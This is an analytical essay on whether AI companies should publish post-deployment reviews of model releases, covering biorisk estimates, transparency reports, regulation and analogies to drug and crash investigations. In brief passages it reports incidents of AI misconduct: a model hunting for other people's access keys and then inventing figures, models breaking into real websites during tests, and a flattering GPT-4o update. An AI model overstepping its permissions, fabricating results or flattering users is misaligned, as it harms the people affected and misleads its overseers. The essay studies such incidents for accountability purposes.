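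Other estimates divide the risk differently. Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) multiplies six quantities, from the number of people with relevant training to the number of deaths if an outbreak spreads widely, and covers only individuals and very small groups. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts about human-caused epidemics, whether or not the model's weights are open.

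| Estimate | Yearly chance of an epidemic | Deaths if it happens | Extra deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Up by somewhat more than 0.1 points | About 30 million | About 100,000 |
| Righetti | Up from 0.15% to 1.0% | About 2.5 million | About 12,000 |
| *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk* | Up from 0.3% to 1.5% | At least 100,000 | At least 1,200 |

Righetti also arrives at about $100 billion a year, but this agreement is misleading because he values a death at roughly $8 million. At that value, Greenblatt's 100,000 deaths would cost about $800 billion. Righetti's estimate for total deaths with AI help is 14,000 a year, with a range of 1,200 to 305,000. The experts and forecasters who reviewed his work gave a median of 8,000.

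Experiments can improve one of the inputs, the estimated risk of a major outbreak. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a trial in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks for eight weeks. Of those with AI models from mid-2025, 5.2% completed the three main tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be chance. Forecasters who saw the result lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. That is a substantial change from one trial, but the trial provides little evidence about stronger models and none about how many people would attempt an attack.

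Critics can also dispute the sum's baseline, meaning what would have happened without the release. The damage from one release is smaller if another company would soon have published an equivalent model, or if criminals can get past the safeguards on hosted models.

Despite the deaths, Greenblatt thinks releasing such models is probably net positive, because outside researchers could use them to make later AI safer and the public would take the risks more seriously. He expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average, or 1.6 billion people. Reducing that expected toll by one part in 16,000 would save 100,000 lives, so his conclusion also depends on an effect far too small to measure.

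One reader replied that safety researchers had hardly used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, companies could provide most of the research benefit by publishing only small models. Another reader pointed out that open weights also give powerful AI to governments that could not build it, such as North Korea's. Both are good reasons to doubt that the release would reduce the later risk at all.

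### Near misses and hindsight

If nobody uses a released model to start a pandemic, a reviewer who counts only deaths will record no harm, even if the expected harm was enormous. Near misses provide better evidence because there are more of them. Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt an attack, and each must get past three barriers, each of which stops 90% of the people who reach it. On average, the last barrier stops nine people and one succeeds.

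If a release doubles the number of attempts, the expected number of successful attacks rises from one a year to two. But two or more would happen in about 26% of years even without the release. The expected number of attempts stopped at the last barrier rises from 9 to 18, and 18 or more would happen in only about 0.5% of years without the release. Counting near misses can therefore reveal a change that probably wouldn't be clear from counting disasters.

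A count of near misses can mislead if the barriers change. Better policing at the last barrier turns attacks that would have succeeded into near misses, so a higher count could mean people are safer. Reviewers should record how far each attempt got and what stopped it. Counting near misses is of little use for AI takeover, because nobody knows what the barriers are or how often each would hold.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe, after learning what happened, that it was easy to predict. Unlike the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found, it makes reviewers misjudge what people could have known beforehand. For example, a reviewer might think the investment boom after ChatGPT was obvious in advance, even though some OpenAI employees expected the product to flop.

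Written forecasts are the best protection against hindsight bias. Before the laboratory trial finished, the median forecaster in Parry and colleagues' survey expected 27% of novices with AI to complete the main tasks, about five times the real figure. If the researchers had asked only afterwards, many forecasters might have remembered being more sceptical.

### Total, list or judge the process

A company has to decide whether to release a model, and any decision implies some weighing of the effects. Writing the weights down lets other people challenge them. That is a good reason to calculate a total, but not to trust it when one effect of unknown size can outweigh all the others.

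A total also depends on whether harming people counts for more than failing to help them. Richens and colleagues represent this with a number λ, which they call harm aversion:

adjusted result = benefit − (1 + λ) × harm

If a release does $10 billion of good and $6 billion of harm, the ordinary total is +$4 billion. If a reviewer instead counts each dollar of harm as 1 + λ dollars, the total is −$2 billion at λ = 1 and changes sign at λ ≈ 0.67. The reviewer can't determine from data which λ to use.

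The alternative is to report each channel separately and let readers apply their own values. EPA partly did this by publishing a long list of effects it could not price, and it wrote that cost-benefit analysis should "inform, but not dictate" decisions. But a list lets people emphasize whichever effects they prefer. A company could fill a page with well-measured benefits and give acceleration a single line, which would make the best-measured effects look the most important.

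A better compromise is to total the channels that have usable estimates, then report how large the unmeasured effect would have to be to reverse the result. For ChatGPT, a reviewer could report a gain of $0.7 billion to $50 billion before counting acceleration, and the break-even risk. Readers who disagree about the release would then know that they mostly disagree about how much safer an extra year would make advanced AI.

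Some people would rather judge how the company made its decision. They ask whether it tested for the main dangers, wrote down what it expected, and decided in advance what would make it stop. A reviewer can answer these questions from documents, and the approach avoids both outcome bias and hindsight bias. But it doesn't show whether the release left the world better off.

Greenblatt treats the two questions separately. He thinks an open-weight release of a model that could help amateurs make biological weapons would probably do more good than harm. He would still call the release "a unilateral and aggressive action" unless an impartial and legitimate third party had made the decision. He also considers it unacceptable for a company to release such a model without seriously testing it and trying to reduce the danger.

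## Should AI companies commit to publishing post-deployment reviews?

To judge a release, a reviewer needs to know what the company expected and what happened, and the company holds most of the records of both. Companies could therefore commit to publishing post-deployment reviews that estimate what a release caused and compare that with what the company had predicted. OpenAI's 2019 reports on GPT-2 were an early attempt. Companies publish much more today, but very little of it estimates what would have happened without a release.

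A commitment to publish reviews would be worthwhile for the few releases a year that add the most capability, provided people outside the company write them.

### What companies publish

The public knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but not how common most harms are. That is the main finding of Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which covers more than 150 documents about 13 organisations. For example, developers report the AI-generated child sexual abuse material they find, but their publications don't show how common other kinds of misuse are. The leading organisations have made significant progress in sharing usage data. The others' progress is less clear, because the report rates it as limited in one table and moderate in another.

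Developers also rarely publish tests of a model once it is out. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2026), Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues collected 1,493 results that companies, universities and non-profits had published about their own models' bias, energy use, privacy and similar matters. Only 191 of these (13%) came out after the model did. The later results tended to be more thorough, but some were very late, such as fairness results for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which appeared a year and a half after its release.

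Even 13% overstates how often developers look back at what a release did, because Reuel and colleagues counted tests that a developer can run without knowing how anyone uses the model, such as whether it repeats stereotypes. They left out effects on society, such as inequality.

Companies report individual failures more quickly. On September 16, 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with reports on six cases of unexpected or worrying behaviour. In one, a model searched public code for other people's access keys, then invented earnings figures when it could not get the real ones. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases that involve other organisations can take longer.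 The earliest incident happened in October 2025, about 11 months before OpenAI published it, so a short deadline achieves little if the company notices the problem late.

Incident reports, such as OpenAI's explanation of why it withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in 2025, help other developers look for the same fault. But we can't infer the total number of incidents from the number of reports. Anthropic gave a total when it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three in which its models had broken into real websites. US Representative Casar complained in a letter that the company had still not fully explained which models and dates those runs covered, or whether it could now confirm that there were no other incidents (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026).

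Anthropic's Risk Reports are much broader. They appear every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* is 186 pages long. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz at first doubted that these reports would be useful but has changed his mind. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), he points out that Anthropic assesses both the total risk from its models and the marginal risk given that other companies' models exist.

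The reports also contain bad news about Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes how the company's filters against biological weapons failed to run on contractors' conversations for 11 months. In the same edition of the reports, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" in February to "low". Publicly revising an earlier verdict is part of what a post-deployment review should do.

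But the Risk Reports are about how dangerous Anthropic's models are now. In the February edition, the company set out to evaluate the catastrophic risk its systems pose, not whether releasing one of them had left people better or worse off. The August edition comes closer to that second question. In it, Anthropic accepts that it speeds up its rivals, who copy its models' outputs, use Claude in their own research and learn from its success what is possible. It weighs this against benefits such as Project Glasswing and concludes that its continued development of AI passes a cost-benefit test. Mowshowitz sees some merit in the argument but replies, "They would think that." The conclusion is also about the company as a whole, so it doesn't show whether any particular release was a good idea.

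Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) comes closest to a counterfactual. It describes people who misused Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, and tries to estimate how much more harm they did with AI than they would have done without it. This is the right kind of comparison, but the baseline assumes they would have had no AI at all. Some of them would have switched to another company's model, so the harm that depended on access to Claude is probably smaller than the report's estimate.

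Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company promises to repeat every year, has the same problem with benefits. Anthropic writes that defenders used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws "before attackers could exploit them". To credit a release with this benefit, we would need to know how many of the flaws defenders would have found anyway and how many they have fixed. Anthropic's updates on Project Glasswing gave some figures for fixes but no estimate of what older tools would have found.

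### What the law requires

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Companies that sign the Act's voluntary code of practice agree to send a first report on an incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on the type of harm, and to update their risk assessments of their most capable models at least every six months. Most of this information goes to the regulator, not the public.

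California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a report whenever they release a new frontier model. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law defines these incidents so narrowly that ordinary fraud committed with a chatbot would not count. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Matias and Zhang (2026) note in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that the act also requires safety protocols, testing and regular audits, and creates an agency to enforce the law.

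None of these rules requires a company to estimate what would have happened without a release, even once it has real data, though companies already make such comparisons beforehand. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons, which depends on how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to additional harm compared with a world without generative AI. Both companies therefore accept that risk has to be measured against a baseline.

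Matias and Zhang also criticise incident reporting. No standards exist for what counts as an AI incident, and they argue that the RAISE Act gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting. Developers of open-weight models often can't see incidents, so Matias and Zhang want reports from everyone in the supply chain, including the companies that run the models.

### Drugs, regulations and plane crashes

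Drug regulators can make companies study a product after launch, because trials before approval are usually too small and too short to reveal rare harms. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gained broad power to order such studies in 2007. It can also look for side effects in insurance and medical records.

The painkiller Vioxx shows how much a review can depend on its baseline. Merck launched the drug in 1999. In a trial published the next year, patients who took Vioxx had at least four times as many heart attacks as patients who took naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protects the heart, which would mean Vioxx was harmless. The trial couldn't show whether this was true, because no group took a placebo. In a later trial with a placebo group, patients on Vioxx had 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patients a year, compared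 with 0.78 on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

The difference is about 7 extra events a year per 1,000 patients. A doctor with 50 patients on Vioxx would have seen about one extra event every three years, too rarely to notice. Harm from a chatbot could go unnoticed in the same way.

David Graham, a drug safety scientist at the FDA, first estimated from one health insurer's records that Vioxx had caused nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. When he and his colleagues used the risks from Merck's own trials instead, they estimated 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease. The researchers had randomised trials and the records of more than a million patients, yet their figures differ by up to a factor of five, partly because they count slightly different things. Reviewers of an AI release will usually have less evidence.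 But even the lowest Vioxx figure was high enough to matter to anyone deciding whether to keep the drug on sale.

Governments also review their own rules. In the United Kingdom, many regulations that affect businesses require the minister to publish a review within five years. The review must state what the regulation was meant to achieve, how far it has succeeded, and whether a less burdensome rule could achieve the same aim. AI companies' reports mostly lack this kind of comparison with a named alternative. The department responsible for the rule usually writes the review, and an independent committee checks the quality of the evidence. Five years would be too long for AI, since a typical frontier model has lost nearly all its customers by then.

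Accident investigators are more independent. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes but does not make aviation rules. It can demand documents and wreckage. Engineers from the manufacturer take part, because they know the aircraft best, but the board writes the conclusions. It can't force anyone to follow its recommendations, though the transport department has to respond to them within 90 days. People who sue for damages cannot use the board's conclusions in court, which gives companies one less reason to resist an investigation.

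This approach suits events such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, where something has obviously gone wrong and investigators can work backwards from it. It is less suited to a slow rise in fraud, and it doesn't measure benefits.

| | Access to evidence | Independence | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug studies after launch | The regulator can order studies and search medical records | Medium: the company often runs the study, but the regulator checks it | Warnings, restrictions or withdrawal |
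| UK reviews of regulations | The government's own data and surveys of businesses | Low: the department reviews its own rule, with an outside check | The government keeps, changes or repeals the rule |
| Accident investigation | Legal power to demand evidence | High: a separate agency writes the report | Recommendations that others must answer but can reject |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Whatever the company shares | Low: the company writes them, and outsiders review some sections | Mostly up to the company |

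Outside reviewers of the Risk Reports have had varying access. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers part of the February edition. For that review, METR had seen five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, had only the company's internal version of the August edition. Anthropic could also veto or redact their review. It did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions, but a harsher review might never have appeared. METR expects different terms in future because Anthropic has announced new arrangements for independent evaluators.

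### What a commitment could achieve

Companies would learn more from their releases if they had to review them on a fixed date. Jack Clark explained five years after GPT-2's release that OpenAI had overestimated the skills of the people likely to misuse it. A review after two years might have reached the same conclusion before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which anyone could use.

A commitment would also press companies to report things that don't help them sell. An employee of one AI company told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another, asked about environmental effects, said that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". A company can easily stay silent about a subject when nobody expects a report, but if it had promised a review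 by a certain date, people would notice when none appeared.

Post-deployment reviews would create a record of how good a company's forecasts are, which is the benefit that current reports provide least. Suppose a company registers 40 predictions over a few releases, each giving some harm a 10% chance of exceeding a stated level. If the company is well calibrated, about four of the 40 harms will exceed their levels. If ten do, the company has probably been too optimistic, because a well-calibrated forecaster would see ten or more only about 0.5% of the time if the predictions were independent. But several harms from one release may exceed their levels for the same reason, so the real evidence would be weaker, and it would take many releases to judge a company's forecasts well.

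A record of how a company's predictions turned out would matter most for dangers that nobody can measure directly. If its predictions about fraud and about its rivals' progress have usually been wrong in the same direction, we should trust its judgement about catastrophic risks less. Accurate forecasts of fraud are weaker evidence that the company would be right about catastrophes, because catastrophes are a very different kind of event.

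### Objections

A company's lawyers may be the first to object, because victims could sue using a review that concludes a release caused 1,500 frauds. The fear is realistic. Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle claims over its painkiller Vioxx. Reuel and colleagues suggest *safe harbours*, which are legal protections for companies that report honestly. The rule for the NTSB is a good model because it is narrow. Courts can't use the board's conclusions about the cause of an accident, but victims can still use the facts and call their own experts. Broader protection would let a company escape responsibility by publishing a review. Without any protection, companies might stop writing down their worries before a release, which would leave reviewers with less evidence than they have now.

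Companies also can't be trusted to judge themselves. After the break-in at Hugging Face, both OpenAI and outsiders from METR and Redwood Research published reports on it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, notes that OpenAI's report, unlike METR's, quotes almost none of the models' reasoning. Merck's explanation for the heart attacks among Vioxx patients also suited its own interests. But a company's reports about itself can still be useful. Anthropic disclosed in one that its biological weapons filters had failed, and its admissions are much more credible than its conclusion that its work does more good than harm. A review should therefore use the company's facts but leave the judgment to outsiders.

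Some details in a post-deployment review could help attackers, such as how people got past a safeguard that the company still uses. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) shows a partial solution. The company removed text that could increase misuse or reveal trade secrets, but showed all of the removed text to METR and an internal review team and asked both whether the cuts were appropriate. Most of a review would be safe to publish, since an attacker gains little from learning how many frauds there were.

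Cost is a weaker objection for large companies. If a thorough review cost $5 million, it would take 0.02% of OpenAI's annual revenue at its early 2026 rate, but 10% for a company with $50 million in revenue. Reuel and colleagues warn that new reporting duties could burden small developers disproportionately. A commitment should therefore apply only to large companies and major releases.

The most serious practical problem is timing. If a company has to finish a safety document before it can release a model, the staff who write it will be under great pressure to finish quickly. The document may then be poor, and safety researchers will lose time they could have spent better. A rule that applies only to released models also does not address dangers from models that a company uses internally, and it gives the company a reason to keep its best model to itself. The August Risk Report already covers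 one such internal model, Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic does not plan to release it, so a law that required only reviews of public releases would not cover it.

Setting the deadline some months after the release removes most of the pressure, because nobody has to delay a launch to finish the review. The predictions still have to be ready before launch, so they should be short. A page of numbers is enough, and the company should already have most of them if it has thought about the decision to release. Companies should also have to report every few months on any internal model that is much more capable than the ones they sell.

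Finally, Reuel and colleagues point out that results published long after a release come too late for people choosing a model. That is true of a review after two years and partly true of one after six months. But both are mainly for whoever decides about the next release.

### A workable review

The company should write down its predictions before launch and deposit them with someone outside. Each prediction needs a number, a date and a data source that will settle it. Anthropic has done something similar for its own safety work. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a goal, set in February 2026, to build a system by January 2027 that matches all the participants in Anthropic's public bug bounty programme combined at finding ways past its filters. The company explained in advance how it would judge success, and it announced in October that it had met the goal. But it stated only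 "moderate confidence", which can't be scored, and it judged its own success. The goal was also about what Anthropic would build, while a review needs predictions about how a model will affect other people.

The company should name the baseline at the same time, so that nobody can choose a flattering one later. It should usually be the most realistic alternative the company considered, such as a restricted release or a launch six months later. Critics may care about a different baseline, so reviewers should be free to add one.

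Much of the evidence for a review disappears unless the company plans to keep it. The company should save a random sample of conversations each month, records of when it changed its safeguards, and working copies of the new model and the one it replaced. To protect users' privacy, outside researchers could study the conversations on the company's computers without taking copies. Where possible, the company should also choose at random who gets access first, which would give reviewers a fair comparison group for a few weeks. Random access would be a bad idea if the model is mainly useful for defence and some users urgently need it.

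Open-weight releases have to be reviewed differently because the developer has no records of use. Reviewers would have to rely on companies that host the model, on crime statistics and on surveys of victims. In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, Tanjaya and Pratt recommend that governments plan national systems to monitor AI after deployment, and the best reason to do so is the lack of developer records for open-weight models.

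The first review should appear six months after launch, while the company can still change the product. The second should appear 24 months after launch, because some effects take longer to emerge. A six-month review of Claude Mythos Preview would have appeared in early October 2026, before Britain's cyber security agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Two years is also long enough to see when open-weight models catch up.

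People with no stake in the company should write both reviews. Reviewers whom the company chooses and pays have a reason to judge it leniently, so an independent fund or a government body should choose them, even if the money comes from AI companies. The company could correct mistakes and ask for redactions but not veto the review, and the reviewers should publish how many redactions they made and why. Matias and Zhang's call for strong standards on conflicts of interest applies here too, since many AI safety experts have worked for the companies or hope to.

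Finally, the company should say in advance how the results will affect its next decision. For example, it could promise to add a particular safeguard to its next model if a harm exceeds a certain level. It could still break the promise, but it would have to do so in public. Companies can start all of this voluntarily, and the first to try it would show which parts work. A voluntary commitment probably won't last if the results are embarrassing, so laws would eventually have to guarantee access to the data and set the review dates.

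### A sketch for one release

Suppose a company plans to release a hosted model that can answer a small business's emails and pay its invoices. The main danger is that criminals will send the model false invoices. The company names its baseline, which is to keep selling its older model and not release the new one for at least a year. It registers four predictions, each with a range that it thinks has an 80% chance of containing the actual result.

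| Measure | Prediction before launch | Result after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Extra value to each business, compared with the older model | $5 to $15 a month | $9 a month |
| Extra invoice frauds per 1,000 businesses | 0 to 0.2 a month | 0.3 a month |
| Time until a rival sells an equivalent | 3 to 8 months | 5 months |
| Time until an open-weight equivalent | 8 to 18 months | Not yet known |

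Before launch, 400,000 businesses sign up. The company gives a random half the new model immediately and keeps the other half on the older one for two more months. During those two months, criminals defraud 600 businesses in the first group and 480 in the second. The difference is 120 frauds, or 0.3 per 1,000 businesses a month, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.14 to 0.46. The company's prediction was probably too optimistic, but the top of the predicted range is inside the interval, so chance could explain the miss.

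The reviewers then estimate the effect of the release. If a million businesses use the model during the five months before the rival's launch, the benefit is 1,000,000 × $9 × 5 = $45 million. The release also causes 1,000 × 0.3 × 5 = 1,500 extra frauds, which cost $7.5 million at $5,000 each. The net benefit is $37.5 million, before counting acceleration and other effects that the reviewers can't price. They report separately how large those effects would have to be to reverse the result.

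The estimate could be wrong because the release may have made the rival hurry. If the rival's dated plans show that it would otherwise have launched after eight months, the benefit rises to $72 million and the fraud losses to $12 million. The rival doesn't have to show anyone those plans, so the reviewers might have to give both estimates. Criminals may also have moved from businesses with the older model to businesses with the new one. In that case, some of the 120 frauds replaced others, and the release did less harm than estimated. The reviewers could check whether fraud in the second group fell when the first group got access.

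Before launch, the company had promised that if the central estimate exceeded 0.25 extra frauds per 1,000 businesses a month, its next model would ask a person before paying anyone new. Because the rule uses the central estimate, the company can't avoid it by pointing out that the true figure might be 0.14. It has to add the safeguard or explain publicly why it won't.

After 24 months, the reviewers check the fourth prediction. If an open-weight equivalent appeared in month 14, they look in the company's access logs for signs that the equivalent's developer trained it on the model's outputs. They also measure fraud again, because the random comparison ended after two months, when criminals were still learning to fool the model. The rate of 0.3 may have been much too low for later months.
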